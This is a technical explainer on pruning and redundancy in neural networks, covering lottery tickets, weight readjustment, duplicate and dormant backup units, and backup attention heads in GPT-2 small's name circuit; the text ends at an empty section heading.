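Fine-tuned networks inherit their weights from the original network. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested whether this matters. They took the small architectures produced by six methods that remove filters or larger parts, gave them new random weights and trained them from scratch. When trained for about as long as the large network, the new networks nearly always matched or beat the fine-tuned ones. A pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning and 73.0 per cent from scratch. A 56-layer ResNet with 80 per cent of its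 channels removed reached 74.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning and 88.7 per cent from scratch. Liu and colleagues suspect that inherited weights can trap a pruned network in a poor solution.

In four of the six methods, a person decides in advance what share of each layer to remove. The pruned architecture is therefore the same whichever filters are removed, so training it from scratch uses no information about which filters the score selected. If the network trained from scratch is as accurate as the pruned one, the preserved filters do not explain the pruned network's accuracy.

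Other methods set the amount pruned from each layer automatically. When one such method removed 60 per cent of VGG-16's channels, it kept all 128 in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh, with little variation over five runs. This pattern suggests which layers have spare capacity, but it doesn't show which individual filters the network relies on.

Even in the original results, the finding did not hold on ImageNet when single weights were removed instead of filters. A ResNet-50 that lost 60 per cent of its convolutional weights reached 76.1 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 74.9 per cent when trained from scratch.

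Later work also disputes the result for filters. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributes it to the fine-tuning schedule. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned their ImageNet networks for 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate (the size of the training steps) used for the large network. With 90 epochs and a decaying learning rate, fine-tuned networks beat those trained from scratch. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports the same advantage for newer methods that jointly adapt the weights and the choice of what to prune.

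Weights inherited from the original network can also be a handicap. *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) studies networks that learn to generate examples like their training data, and compares those pruned and then retrained with those trained at the same sparsity from the start. Retraining restored high quality after lighter pruning, but could not fully reverse the damage from heavier pruning.

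This dispute matters a good deal for finding the best small network. It matters less for explaining the original one, because even where fine-tuning gives higher accuracy, a network that inherited no weights can reach most of that accuracy. An experimenter who reports only the retrained accuracy can't tell how much of it came from the original network.

### Lottery tickets

A third option, besides keeping the trained weights or drawing new ones, is to go back to the weights the network had before training. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. They usually repeated this over several rounds, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time.

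Their hypothesis says that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can learn the task alone, as well and as fast as the whole. Suppose that the full network reaches its lowest error on held-out data after j training steps, with test accuracy a. Let m be a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which weights stay, and let j′ and a′ be the corresponding figures when only those weights train, from the same initial values. The hypothesis is that some mask m with far fewer ones than the network has weights gives

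j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

They call such a subnetwork, with its initial weights, a winning ticket.

In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21 per cent of them reached its lowest held-out error 38 per cent sooner than the full network. Tickets matched the full network until only about 3.6 per cent of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin kept the connections of the 21 per cent ticket but drew new initial weights, the network took 2.5 times as long to learn as the ticket, and its accuracy was half a point lower. The ticket's performance therefore depended on its initial weights as well as its connections.

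Liu and colleagues, who had found random initial weights good enough, tested at two learning rates whether a pruned network does better with its original initial weights. With 80 per cent of the weights removed from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the original values gave 92.75 per cent accuracy at the lower rate and new random ones gave 92.07. At the higher rate, which produced better networks overall, accuracy was 93.74 per cent with the original values and 93.72 with new ones. When they removed whole filters, the original values gave no advantage at either rate. Frankle and Carbin reply that heavily overparameterised networks can lose many weights and still train from a random start, but need the right start when pruned more severely. They found tickets in VGG-19 with as little as 1.5 per cent of the weights, though at the higher learning rate they had to raise the rate gradually at the start of training.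 These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' because the two sets mostly concern different amounts of pruning.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is about whether a subnetwork can be trained well, not how the full network works once trained. It would still be true if the full network and the ticket, trained alone, solved the task by different methods. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but they say they have not tested this. Their tickets also consist of individual weights rather than whole units, so a ticket with few weights may still use most of the network's units.

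Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that a ticket succeeds by relearning the pruned solution it was derived from. It starts in the same basin as that solution, a region of weights from which training leads to the same low-error area, and ends with very similar predictions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the initial weights were no longer good enough, so the ticket had to start from the weights at step 5,000 of the original training. With 80 per cent of the weights removed, it then reached 75.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.8 for the full network and about 70.7 for a sparse network with a random start.

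Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, extended this to the full network. The error stayed low along the straight line between the full network's trained weights and the ticket's, once they had corrected the scale of the activations. Retrained tickets also made similar predictions. Five tickets trained from the same mask and starting weights had a disagreement score, which measures how often their predictions differ, of 0.035 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.093 for five networks trained and pruned independently.

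Adnan and colleagues also explain why a ticket's mask works badly with new initial weights. The numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one network may have the same function as unit 12 in another. They matched the units of two trained networks by their activations and reordered the mask accordingly. At 90 per cent sparsity, this raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.4 per cent, compared with 91.2 for the ticket with its own starting weights. A mask is therefore partly specific to the network it came from. Because of this and the similar predictions, a ticket is better evidence about the original network than if it only matched the original's accuracy, but it doesn't establish which units produced the original's predictions.

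*Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) lets the weights reorganise throughout repeated pruning and retraining instead of resetting them to their early values. It removed up to 98 per cent of connections with little loss, and some networks still functioned with 0.1 per cent of their original parameters. These results are impressive for compression, but after so many rounds the final network could be very different from the original solution.

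### Readjusting only the outgoing weights

A more limited form of retraining changes only the outgoing weights of the remaining units. Because their incoming weights stay fixed, the units respond to every input as before, but the next layer can combine their outputs differently. In the five-unit network, h1 or h2 can then perform the whole task alone, but h3 and h4 cannot.

When the next layer is the output and the error is squared error, ordinary least squares gives the best outgoing weights directly. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) used this method to study student networks with 3 to 20 hidden units that had learned from a teacher network with 10. They removed units greedily and counted how many parameters each student needed to stay within a fixed error. Without readjustment, this count kept growing as the students became wider than the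 teacher, so wider students appeared to need more units for the same function. When they refitted the output layer after each removal, the count stopped growing and approached the number of parameters that the same procedure kept in the teacher.

Removing the extra units from the wide students while keeping the remaining weights fixed hurt performance, so those units were contributing. But the other units could make up for their loss once refitting changed how the output layer combined them. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that the refit is a large intervention, because the output layer holds about half of these networks' weights.

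There is also a way to readjust weights without using the right answers. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) predicts the activations of the removed units from those of the kept ones, then builds the prediction into the next layer. If W_S and W_R are the next layer's weights for the kept and removed units, and B contains the prediction coefficients, the new weights are

W′ = W_S + W_R·Bᵀ

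Suppose we keep h1 and h3 in the five-unit network and remove the other units. Since h2 always equals h1 and h4 always equals h3, both coefficients are 1. The new weight for h1 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the new weight for h3 is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The method's small penalty on large coefficients would shift these values slightly. The readjustment has merged the duplicates and shown that h3 and h4 were unnecessary.

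Such methods have become common for large language models, where, as *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes, fine-tuning after pruning takes too much compute. *Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Language Models* (2025) uses the unpruned neurons to rebuild each layer's original output. Researchers usually fit the correction on a small set of examples, and *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2025) warns that it can overfit them and do worse on other text. If it does, the error on those examples will make the remaining units look better than they are.

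Even a perfect readjustment shows only that the remaining units contain the necessary information. If h5 happened to output x1, changing its outgoing weight from 0 to 1 would make it sufficient by itself, although it contributes nothing to the original network. Experimenters can catch this case by checking the original outgoing weight, but a unit's contribution is harder to determine in a deep network.

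### When a retrained subnetwork is evidence about the original

Suppose an experimenter removes 80 of a layer's 100 units, retrains the network and regains the original accuracy. If 20 units chosen at random also reach that accuracy after retraining, or if 20 new units do when trained from scratch, the result shows that 20 units can learn the task. It gives no reason to think that the original network relied on the 20 units the experimenter kept.

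If the chosen units recover and both controls fail, the pruned network kept something useful from the original. That could be information already present in the units' activations, or just a good starting point for learning. Readjusting only the outgoing weights helps to separate these possibilities, because if that restores the output, the information was already in the activations. If the output survives with no readjustment at all, the chosen units were sufficient with the weights they had, subject to the usual doubts about the values used to replace the removed units.

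The retraining goal also matters. *STARFISH* (2026) defines recovery as regaining the full network's accuracy while the removed weights stay removed. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, so a pruned network can meet this goal by learning a new solution. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) instead trains 1,200 pruned image classifiers to match the full network's output probabilities, without labels. A network that meets this stricter goal reproduces the original's mistakes as well as its right answers, but it may still compute them differently.

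Comparing the remaining units' activations before and after retraining is a direct way to check whether the network learned a new solution. In the five-unit network, h1 outputs x1 both before and after, so the retrained network still uses a signal that the original used. If h3 is the only unit left and learns the task instead, its output changes from x2 to x1, so the solution is new even though the unit came from the old network.

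## Why wide networks end up with spare units, and of what kinds

Nobody knows how many hidden units an image classifier needs, so nobody can say exactly how many are spare. The teacher-student setting avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the teacher network that labels the data. If the teacher has two hidden units and no smaller network computes the same function, a student with five has three more than it needs. Physicists have studied learning in this way since the 1980s, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) recount in *Neural networks*.

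### How several units come to copy one

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, trained students that had more hidden units than their teachers. The inputs were random numbers, the labels contained a little random noise, and each example appeared only once. After each example, training changes the incoming weights of student unit k by

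−(η/√N) · vₖ · g′(λₖ) · Δ · x

Here x is the input, N is the number of input values, η is the learning rate and vₖ is the unit's outgoing weight. The term g′(λₖ) is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at its current total input, and Δ is the error of the network's output.

All the information about the target is in Δ, which is the same for every unit. Suppose two student units both start out somewhat similar to one teacher unit. Moving either of them closer to it reduces the error, so both move closer. Once their outgoing weights add up to the teacher unit's outgoing weight, the error disappears, and nothing further changes how that total is split between them, because every split gives the same output.

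In one run, the teacher had two units, each with an outgoing weight of 4, and the student had five units. Two of the student's units ended up close to the first teacher unit and three close to the second. Within each group, the outgoing weights added up to about 4.

Such copies can make a network more accurate, because noise in the labels leaves each copy slightly wrong in its own way. Suppose that three units compute x1 with independent random errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, each with mean 0 and variance v, and that each unit has an outgoing weight of 1/3. The output is

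(x1 + e₁)/3 + (x1 + e₂)/3 + (x1 + e₃)/3 = x1 + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3

If three copies of a unit have independent errors, each with variance v, the variance of the summed errors is 3v. Averaging the copies divides the sum by 3 and its variance by 9, so the mean squared error is v/3, compared with v for a single copy with an outgoing weight of 1. Averaging helps less if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the mean squared error is 2v/3.

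All three units are redundant, but they still improve the result. The table gives the mean squared error for v = 0.03, with x1 equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Copies kept | Weights as trained | Outgoing weights rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.030 |

Removing one of the three copies multiplies the error by six if the other weights stay as trained. Nearly all of that increase comes from losing a third of the signal, which rescaling the other two weights restores. After rescaling, the error is still 0.015 rather than the original 0.010, because the network now averages two copies instead of three.

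Goldt and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks whose units used a sigmoidal function. For a teacher with one unit and a small learning rate, the student's final error is approximately

η(σv\*)² / (2√3·π·K)

where σ is the size of the label noise, v\* is the teacher's outgoing weight and K is the number of student units. Doubling the number of student units therefore halves the error. Very wide students did not always get there, because some stalled for a long time with their units unevenly divided among the teacher's.

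### When the outgoing weights are fixed

Many theoretical studies fix every outgoing weight and train only the incoming ones. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) still describes this as a standard model and leaves learned outgoing weights to future work. This matters here because, if every outgoing weight is 1, three copies of x1 add up to 3·x1, and the units can't split one outgoing weight between them.

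Goldt and colleagues found that in sigmoidal networks of this kind, each teacher unit ends up with one matching student unit. The surplus units behave as if they were learning from teacher units whose weights are all zero. They carry no information about the answer, but the label noise keeps disturbing their weights, and this adds noise to the output. With L surplus units and M teacher units, the final error for a small learning rate is approximately

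(σ²η / 2π) · (L + M/√3)

Each surplus unit adds about 1.7 times as much error as a useful one. For a teacher with one unit and an outgoing weight of 1, widening the student from one unit to three multiplies the error by about 4.5. If the student instead learns its outgoing weights, the same widening divides the error by three.

Deleting a surplus unit should therefore lower the error of the network with fixed outgoing weights, whereas deleting a copy raises the error of the network with learned outgoing weights. Both units are spare in that a smaller network could compute the teacher's function.

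The harm depends on the noise. Without it, students of every width eventually match the teacher perfectly. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) cites an earlier finding that surplus units in such networks do not learn at all, and reports that researchers had seen all the units learn only when both layers were trained. Goldt and colleagues also found that the harm persisted with images of handwritten digits as inputs, and that weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, did not remove it. With small training sets, however, the best students were wider than their teachers.

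### Copies or idle units

Sharing is less clear with ReLU units. When Goldt's group trained both layers of ReLU networks, the final error stayed about the same as width increased, instead of falling. They suggest this is because ReLU students don't specialise, meaning that each student unit partly resembles the teacher's units and no clear groups of copies form.

In *Luck Matters*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe a third outcome, also for ReLU networks. They prove that, under certain conditions, student units that happen to start close to a teacher unit converge to it, while the outgoing weights of the other student units shrink to zero. These other units are then irrelevant, like h5 in the five-unit network, and an experimenter can delete them. They offer this as an explanation of lottery tickets, with the lucky units as the winners.

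Tian and colleagues' proof assumes that two teacher units are rarely active on the same input. This may explain why their results differ from Goldt's. The ReLU units in Goldt's work had no biases, so each was active on half of all inputs and any two were often active together. As evidence that the assumption is realistic, Tian and colleagues report that most biases in the normalisation layers of several trained image classifiers are negative, which makes units active less often.

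Real data also differ from the random inputs used in most of this theory. In an image, for example, nearby pixels tend to have similar values. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, generated inputs with a simpler underlying structure and found that hidden units still specialised. Specialisation makes clean copying possible, so the result gives some reason to expect copies outside the idealised setting, though it doesn't show how common they are.

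### Why the extra width helps

A network with just enough hidden units for a task can be much harder to train than a wider one. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) built a deliberately difficult teacher network with four hidden units and 16 inputs, then trained 1,024 students of the same size. Only two learned the teacher's function. They then used the same amount of computation to train 128 students that were eight times as wide, and 72 succeeded.

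The small students usually got stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Extra units give training more ways to reach a good solution, but training doesn't remove them afterwards.

Some tasks need this help more than others. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) compared teachers with the same number of units but differently arranged weights. In almost every setting, students succeeded most often when the teacher's units were as different from one another as possible, with half of the outgoing weights positive and half negative. They succeeded least often when the teacher's units all had similar incoming weights and the same outgoing weight. This may be surprising, since similar units give the student a single main pattern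 to learn before the details.

Two of the ways students failed matter for a removal test. In an idealised analysis of two-unit networks, both student units could settle on the same teacher unit, leaving the other teacher unit unmatched. In simulations, ReLU units also drifted "out of bounds", becoming either inactive or active on every example. Fewer units drifted and more students succeeded when the outgoing weights learned faster and the hidden units' biases learned more slowly.

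Most of these students had as many units as their teachers, so they needed all of them. A duplicate or inactive unit therefore doesn't prove that the task needs fewer units than the network has. In the two-unit case, merging the duplicates would give a one-unit network that reproduces the student perfectly, but the student never learned the task. An experimenter could discover this by measuring the student's error on the task, but not by only comparing the pruned network with the student.

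### Spare units in a perfect student

Martinelli and colleagues also worked out which kinds of hidden unit a student can contain if it matches its teacher exactly. Besides the duplicates and cancelling copies that Theiss and colleagues describe, there are several kinds that depend on biases or on the nonlinear function:

| Kind | What it adds to the output | How to remove it without changing the output |
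|---|---|---|
| Duplicates of a teacher unit | That unit's contribution | Keep one and give it the total outgoing weight |
| Copies whose outgoing weights add up to zero | Nothing | Delete the whole group |
| Unit with no incoming weights | A constant | Delete it and adjust the output bias |
| ReLU units with opposite incoming weights and biases, whose outgoing weights add up to zero | A weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant | Delete it together with the groups that cancel it |
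| ReLU unit that is never active | Nothing | Delete it |
| ReLU unit that is always active | A weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant | Replace it with that sum |

The groups with opposite incoming weights are the hardest to spot. They exist because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

for any number z. Two ReLU units can therefore pass on a plain sum of the inputs, and several such pairs can cancel. With inputs p and q, for example, the following six units always add up to zero:

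ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q) − ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q)

The three pairs give p, q and −(p + q), which sum to zero. No two of the six units are copies, and no smaller set of them cancels. An experimenter who looked for duplicates, or tested every pair of units by removing both, would conclude that all six matter. Only removing all six at once shows that together they contribute nothing.

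Deletion alone is enough for some of these kinds, but Martinelli and colleagues also had to merge and replace units to reduce a ReLU student with 12 hidden units to its teacher's four, keeping the output the same at every step. They first merge the duplicates and delete the units with near-zero outgoing weights. They then replace the out-of-bounds units with a linear term, merge the units with opposite incoming weights and reverse the signs of some weights.

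### Frivolous units in ordinary networks

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, looked for spare units in networks without a known teacher. They wanted to explain why widening a network rarely makes it less accurate, even though it gives the network more capacity to memorise irrelevant details of its training data.

"Frivolous Units: Wider Networks Are Not Really That Wide" defines two kinds of frivolous unit. Prunable units can be deleted together without much change to the network's output. Redundant units have activations that are weighted sums (linear combinations) of the activations of other units in the same layer. This definition is narrower than redundancy in general, but it includes exact copies.

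The two properties can occur together or separately. Casper and colleagues prove this by doubling the width of a network in three ways, each of which leaves its function unchanged. The table applies their constructions to a network with one unit, which outputs x1 and has an outgoing weight of 1:

| Added unit outputs | Outgoing weights of the original and added units | Is the added unit prunable? | Is it redundant? |
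|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| x2 | 1 and 0 | Yes | No |
| x1 | 50.5 and −49.5 | No | Yes |

In the last row, the two weights add up to 1, so the output is x1. Deleting the added unit leaves 50.5·x1, with a mean squared error of about 1,225, and deleting the original leaves −49.5·x1, with an error of about 1,275. Deleting both gives an error of 0.5. Ranking units by how much error their removal causes would put these two far above any unit in the five-unit network, although one unit with a weight of 1 could replace both.

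To count prunable units, Casper and colleagues removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen units and recorded how many they could remove before 20 per cent of the network's answers changed. Comparing the network's answers with its answers before pruning is a stricter test than comparing accuracy.

One way to count redundant units is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. If 30 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in a layer of 100 units, the layer has 70 redundant units by this measure. The method doesn't identify which units are redundant. For example, if three units output x1, x2 and x1 + x2, one of them is redundant, but it could be any of the three.

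Casper's group trained several kinds of image classifier, and small networks on artificial data, at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. For some of the larger Inception-v3 networks, they could vary the width of only one layer. For each kind of frivolous unit, they calculated a gain, the factor by which their number grows when the width doubles. In an untrained network with random weights, the expected gain is 2, because each kind's share of the units stays the same.

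After training, the gain was above 2 except for redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in a ResNet trained on random labels. So as networks became wider, a growing share of their units was usually frivolous. This increase shows that training, as well as width, produces spare units.

The number of units that weren't prunable also grew, though it less than doubled. Suppose a layer of 100 units has 40 prunable ones, and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.2. The layer of 200 would have 88 prunable units and 112 others, up from 60. By contrast, the cosine networks that Sharma and colleagues pruned kept 10 or 11 units at any width. But Casper and colleagues counted prunable and redundant units separately, and a unit that isn't prunable may still be redundant. The number of units that are neither prunable nor redundant could therefore grow more slowly than either count suggests.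 Casper and colleagues recommend measuring prunability and redundancy together.

Changing only the variance of the initial weights in AlexNets produced a trade-off, with more prunable units in some networks and more redundant ones in others. Drawing the initial weights from a normal rather than a uniform distribution made little difference. Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, which are common ways to prevent overfitting, had only modest effects. The trade-off may be one reason why networks with the same design and data can have different removal curves, since they may differ in how many of their spare units can be deleted and how many are copies.

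Frivolous units also appeared in networks trained on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising each example. The networks of standard width or wider fitted at least 99 per cent of these labels. Having many spare units is therefore not evidence that a network has learned a simple general rule.

Both measures have weaknesses. Random removal probably underestimates how many units could be removed if they were chosen carefully, and a 20 per cent change in the answers is a lot to tolerate, although the trends were similar at other tolerances. The 95 per cent threshold for variance does not account for outgoing weights, so the remaining 5 per cent could include a weak signal that the next layer amplifies and depends on. The results are therefore better evidence of how the number of spare units increases with width than of how many units any one network could lose.

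A wide network may have no frivolous units even when a much smaller network could do the same task. Casper and colleagues imagine data in which the first bit of each input always equals the parity of the other bits (1 if they contain an odd number of ones, 0 otherwise). A network can get the right answer with one unit that reads the first bit. It can also ignore the first bit and use one unit for each combination of the others, which takes eight units if there are three other bits. A removal test would find no spare units among those eight, because each handles a combination that the others don't.

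### Merging instead of deleting

Removing a unit that is redundant in Casper's sense calls for the kind of readjustment that merged the duplicates in the five-unit network. Merging transfers the removed unit's contribution, which deletion alone would lose, to the units that can reproduce it.

Acharyya, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Neural Network Pruning*, calculated how much difference this makes. They considered a student that has learned its teacher perfectly from labels without noise, with Z copies of each of the teacher's M units. If lₘ copies of teacher unit m remain after pruning, the error is

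(v\*²/6) · Σₘ (1 − lₘ/Z)²

where v\* is again the teacher's outgoing weight and the error is half the mean squared difference from the teacher. In their simulations the teacher had two units, each with an outgoing weight of 4, and the student had six. With three copies of each teacher unit, the formula gives:

| Units kept | Weights as trained | Outgoing weights readjusted |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each teacher unit | 2.37 | 0 |
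| Two copies of the same teacher unit | 2.96 | 2.67 |
| None | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The ideal subnetwork keeps one copy of each teacher unit, and it reproduces the teacher perfectly after its weights are readjusted. Before readjustment, it appears to fail, doing only slightly better than a subnetwork that keeps two copies of one teacher unit and none of the other. A test that deletes units without readjusting the remaining weights could therefore easily reject the correct subnetwork.

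Choosing two of the six units at random gives one copy of each teacher unit in nine cases out of 15. Ranking by importance can be worse, because the two highest-ranked units may be copies of the same teacher unit. Acharyya and colleagues prove that a method that favours dissimilar units does better on average than random choice, whether or not the outgoing weights are readjusted afterwards. They also prove that it beats importance ranking, but only for the case where their method gets readjustment and importance ranking does not. They acknowledge that importance ranking with readjustment might do better.

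Comparing the removal of whole units with the removal of single connections showed a similar effect. When pruning is heavy, randomly removing incoming connections can work better than removing even carefully chosen units, because it preserves some information about every teacher unit. Removing the carefully chosen units works better once the outgoing weights of the remaining units are readjusted, so much of the apparent disadvantage of removing whole units came from not merging them.

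In a real network, copies are never exact, and it is hard to tell an imperfect copy from a unit with a slightly different function. Expand-and-Cluster, the method that gives Martinelli's paper its name, deals with this by comparing several students of the same teacher:

1. Train a number of students, each several times wider than the teacher is likely to be, until they match its outputs almost perfectly.
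2. Group the hidden units of all the students by the similarity of their incoming weights.
3. Keep the groups that recur across many students, and discard small or inconsistent ones.
4. Replace each remaining group with one unit, adding up the outgoing weights of any copies within a student.
5. Train the resulting small network a little further.

Units that match the teacher recur across students, while the weights of surplus units differ between students. With students four times as wide as their teachers, the method recovered 118 of 150 artificial teachers. In 111 of those, it found exactly the right number of units, and in the other seven it found at most four too many. For deeper artificial teachers, Martinelli and colleagues used students eight times as wide and recovered the networks with one or two extra units.

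The teachers also included image classifiers with one hidden layer, so the method had to recover networks that had learned from real data. For most of these, it found between 0 and 17 per cent too many units. The worst case was a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, for which it found 1.92 times the true number.

Pruning did much worse at the same job with about as much computation. Martinelli and colleagues tested three pruning methods on student networks four times as wide as a teacher trained on handwritten digits. Two removed small weights but never emptied a whole unit. The third removed whole units, but it could not both reach the teacher's size and closely match its outputs. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that shrinking the network gradually brings back the local minima that the extra width had avoided.

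Merging also has drawbacks. Replacing three noisy copies with the best one loses some of the benefit of averaging them. This is one reason to train the merged network further, but after that training it may no longer describe the original. Expand-and-Cluster also needs students with almost no error, which limited its tests to small networks. Every form of merging compares weights or activations within a layer, so it can miss a backup unit in a later layer that stays inactive until another unit is removed.

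## Backups that look irrelevant until something else is removed

Suppose two hidden units, a and b, always output the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network ought to output that value too, and it computes

min(1, a + b)

A ReLU unit in the next layer can cap the sum s at 1, since min(1, s) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). When a and b both output 1, their sum is 2 and the cap reduces it to 1. If an experimenter sets either unit to zero, the other still brings the sum to 1, so the output doesn't change. Setting both to zero makes the network always output 0, with a mean squared error of 0.5.

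Units h1 and h2 in the five-unit network also duplicate each other, but removing either one raises the error by 0.125. Here, because of the cap, removing a does not change the error at all, and the slope and curvature of the error at a's gate are also zero, since the sum stays at 1 or more however far the gate closes. The same is true of b, so both units score as irrelevant, although each is a dormant backup for the other. A fixed ranking may therefore discard both early. Re-ranking would not, because once a is gone, removing b raises the error by 0.5.

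The concealment also depends on replacing a with zero. Fixing a at its mean of 0.5 instead would make the output 0.5 whenever it should be 0 and raise the error to 0.125.

### What scores from the intact network can miss

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, shows that no score can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit if the score depends only on three measurements made with every other unit in place. These are the unit's activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing the unit alone.

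The proof is a small construction. A main unit supplies a signal q, which is 1 while the unit is present and 0 once it is gone. A backup b and an irrelevant unit n both have an activation of 1, and the network outputs

q + (1 − q)·b

While q is 1, the second term is 0. The derivative of the output with respect to b is 1 − q, which is also 0, and removing b changes nothing. The same is true of n. Since the three measurements are identical for b and n, any score calculated from them is identical too. Without the main unit, however, the output is b, so removing b takes the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

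The proof needs only one example, so it shows that these scores can fail but not how often they do. It also doesn't cover scores that compare units with one another. An experimenter who noticed that a and b always have the same activation might well suspect that one could replace the other. Matching activations wouldn't confirm this, though, since h3 and h4 in the five-unit network also have identical activations, and they cancel.

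### Removing one set before scoring the rest

The remedy in the paper is conditional co-ablation. The experimenter picks a set of units S, removes it, and measures how much more each remaining unit matters than it did before:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

A unit's effect is the change in the network's output when that unit is removed. In the opening example, let S contain only a, and measure each effect as the mean squared change in the output. Then b's score is its effect with a removed minus its effect with a present, or 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Irrelevant units score 0, as do units that matter equally in both conditions, so a high score means that a unit became more important because S was missing.

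A language model outputs a long list of numbers called logits, one for each token that might come next, and converts them into probabilities. If removing a unit changes logit i by vᵢ, the paper defines the size of the effect as

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ·(vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ is the average of the changes, weighted by those probabilities. The result is then averaged over prompts. Subtracting v̄ makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. The formula needs no right answers, only the model's outputs.

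The score is closely related to the interaction effect I(u, s) between two units u and s. This is the effect of removing both units minus the effects of removing each one alone, which applies the joint-effect formula of Chen, He and Mesgarani to removals.

For three units, the interaction is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting the three single effects and the three pair interactions. If S contains s and t, then removing S changes the effect of u by

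I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

For larger sets, the change is the sum of all interactions, of any order, that involve u and at least one member of S. The experimenter gets this sum from one comparison, without measuring each term.

Higher-order interactions can matter when three units are redundant. Suppose the network outputs min(1, a + b + c) and all three units output 1. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every single effect and pair interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the output by 1, so the three-way interaction is 1. An experimenter who tested every pair would conclude that all three units were irrelevant, but testing c after removing a and b would reveal the backup.

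Conditional co-ablation doesn't detect plain duplicates such as h1 and h2. The output of the five-unit network is a sum, so removing h2 always subtracts 0.5·x1 from it, whether or not h1 is present. The extra error from losing h2 does depend on h1, but its effect on the output doesn't, so its conditional co-ablation score is 0. The method finds only units whose influence on the output changes when another unit is removed, so it misses some redundant units.

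### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the name task, also known as indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and it works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
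2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. Three "name movers" attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, oppose the name movers by lowering the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang's group called these two heads negative name movers and speculated that they limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

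To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang's group removed the three they had found all at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one fell by only 5 per cent. They then looked for the heads that most directly favoured the right name after the removal, and called the top eight "backup name movers".

Before the removal, four of these eight behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. One favoured the first mention of "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. So at least some of the eight are not simple spare copies.

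*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the test with zero as the replacement value and an average starting margin of 2.57. The table gives the fall in that margin:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the separate effects roughly add up. But the two groups interact, as a and b do in the opening example, and removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. About half the margin still remains, so other parts of the model can also favour the right name.

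The paper also breaks the margin down by each head's direct contribution. This is what the head's own output adds to the margin, leaving aside its influence on later components:

| | Intact model | Three name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The contributions don't add up to the margin because attention heads are not the only components that affect it.)

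The paper emphasises that the backups' contribution nearly triples. This is a rise of 1.11, while the contribution of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17, so slightly more than half of the replacement comes from outside the backup group. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, so part of the recovery may be reduced opposition to the right name rather than new support for it.

### Recovering the backups

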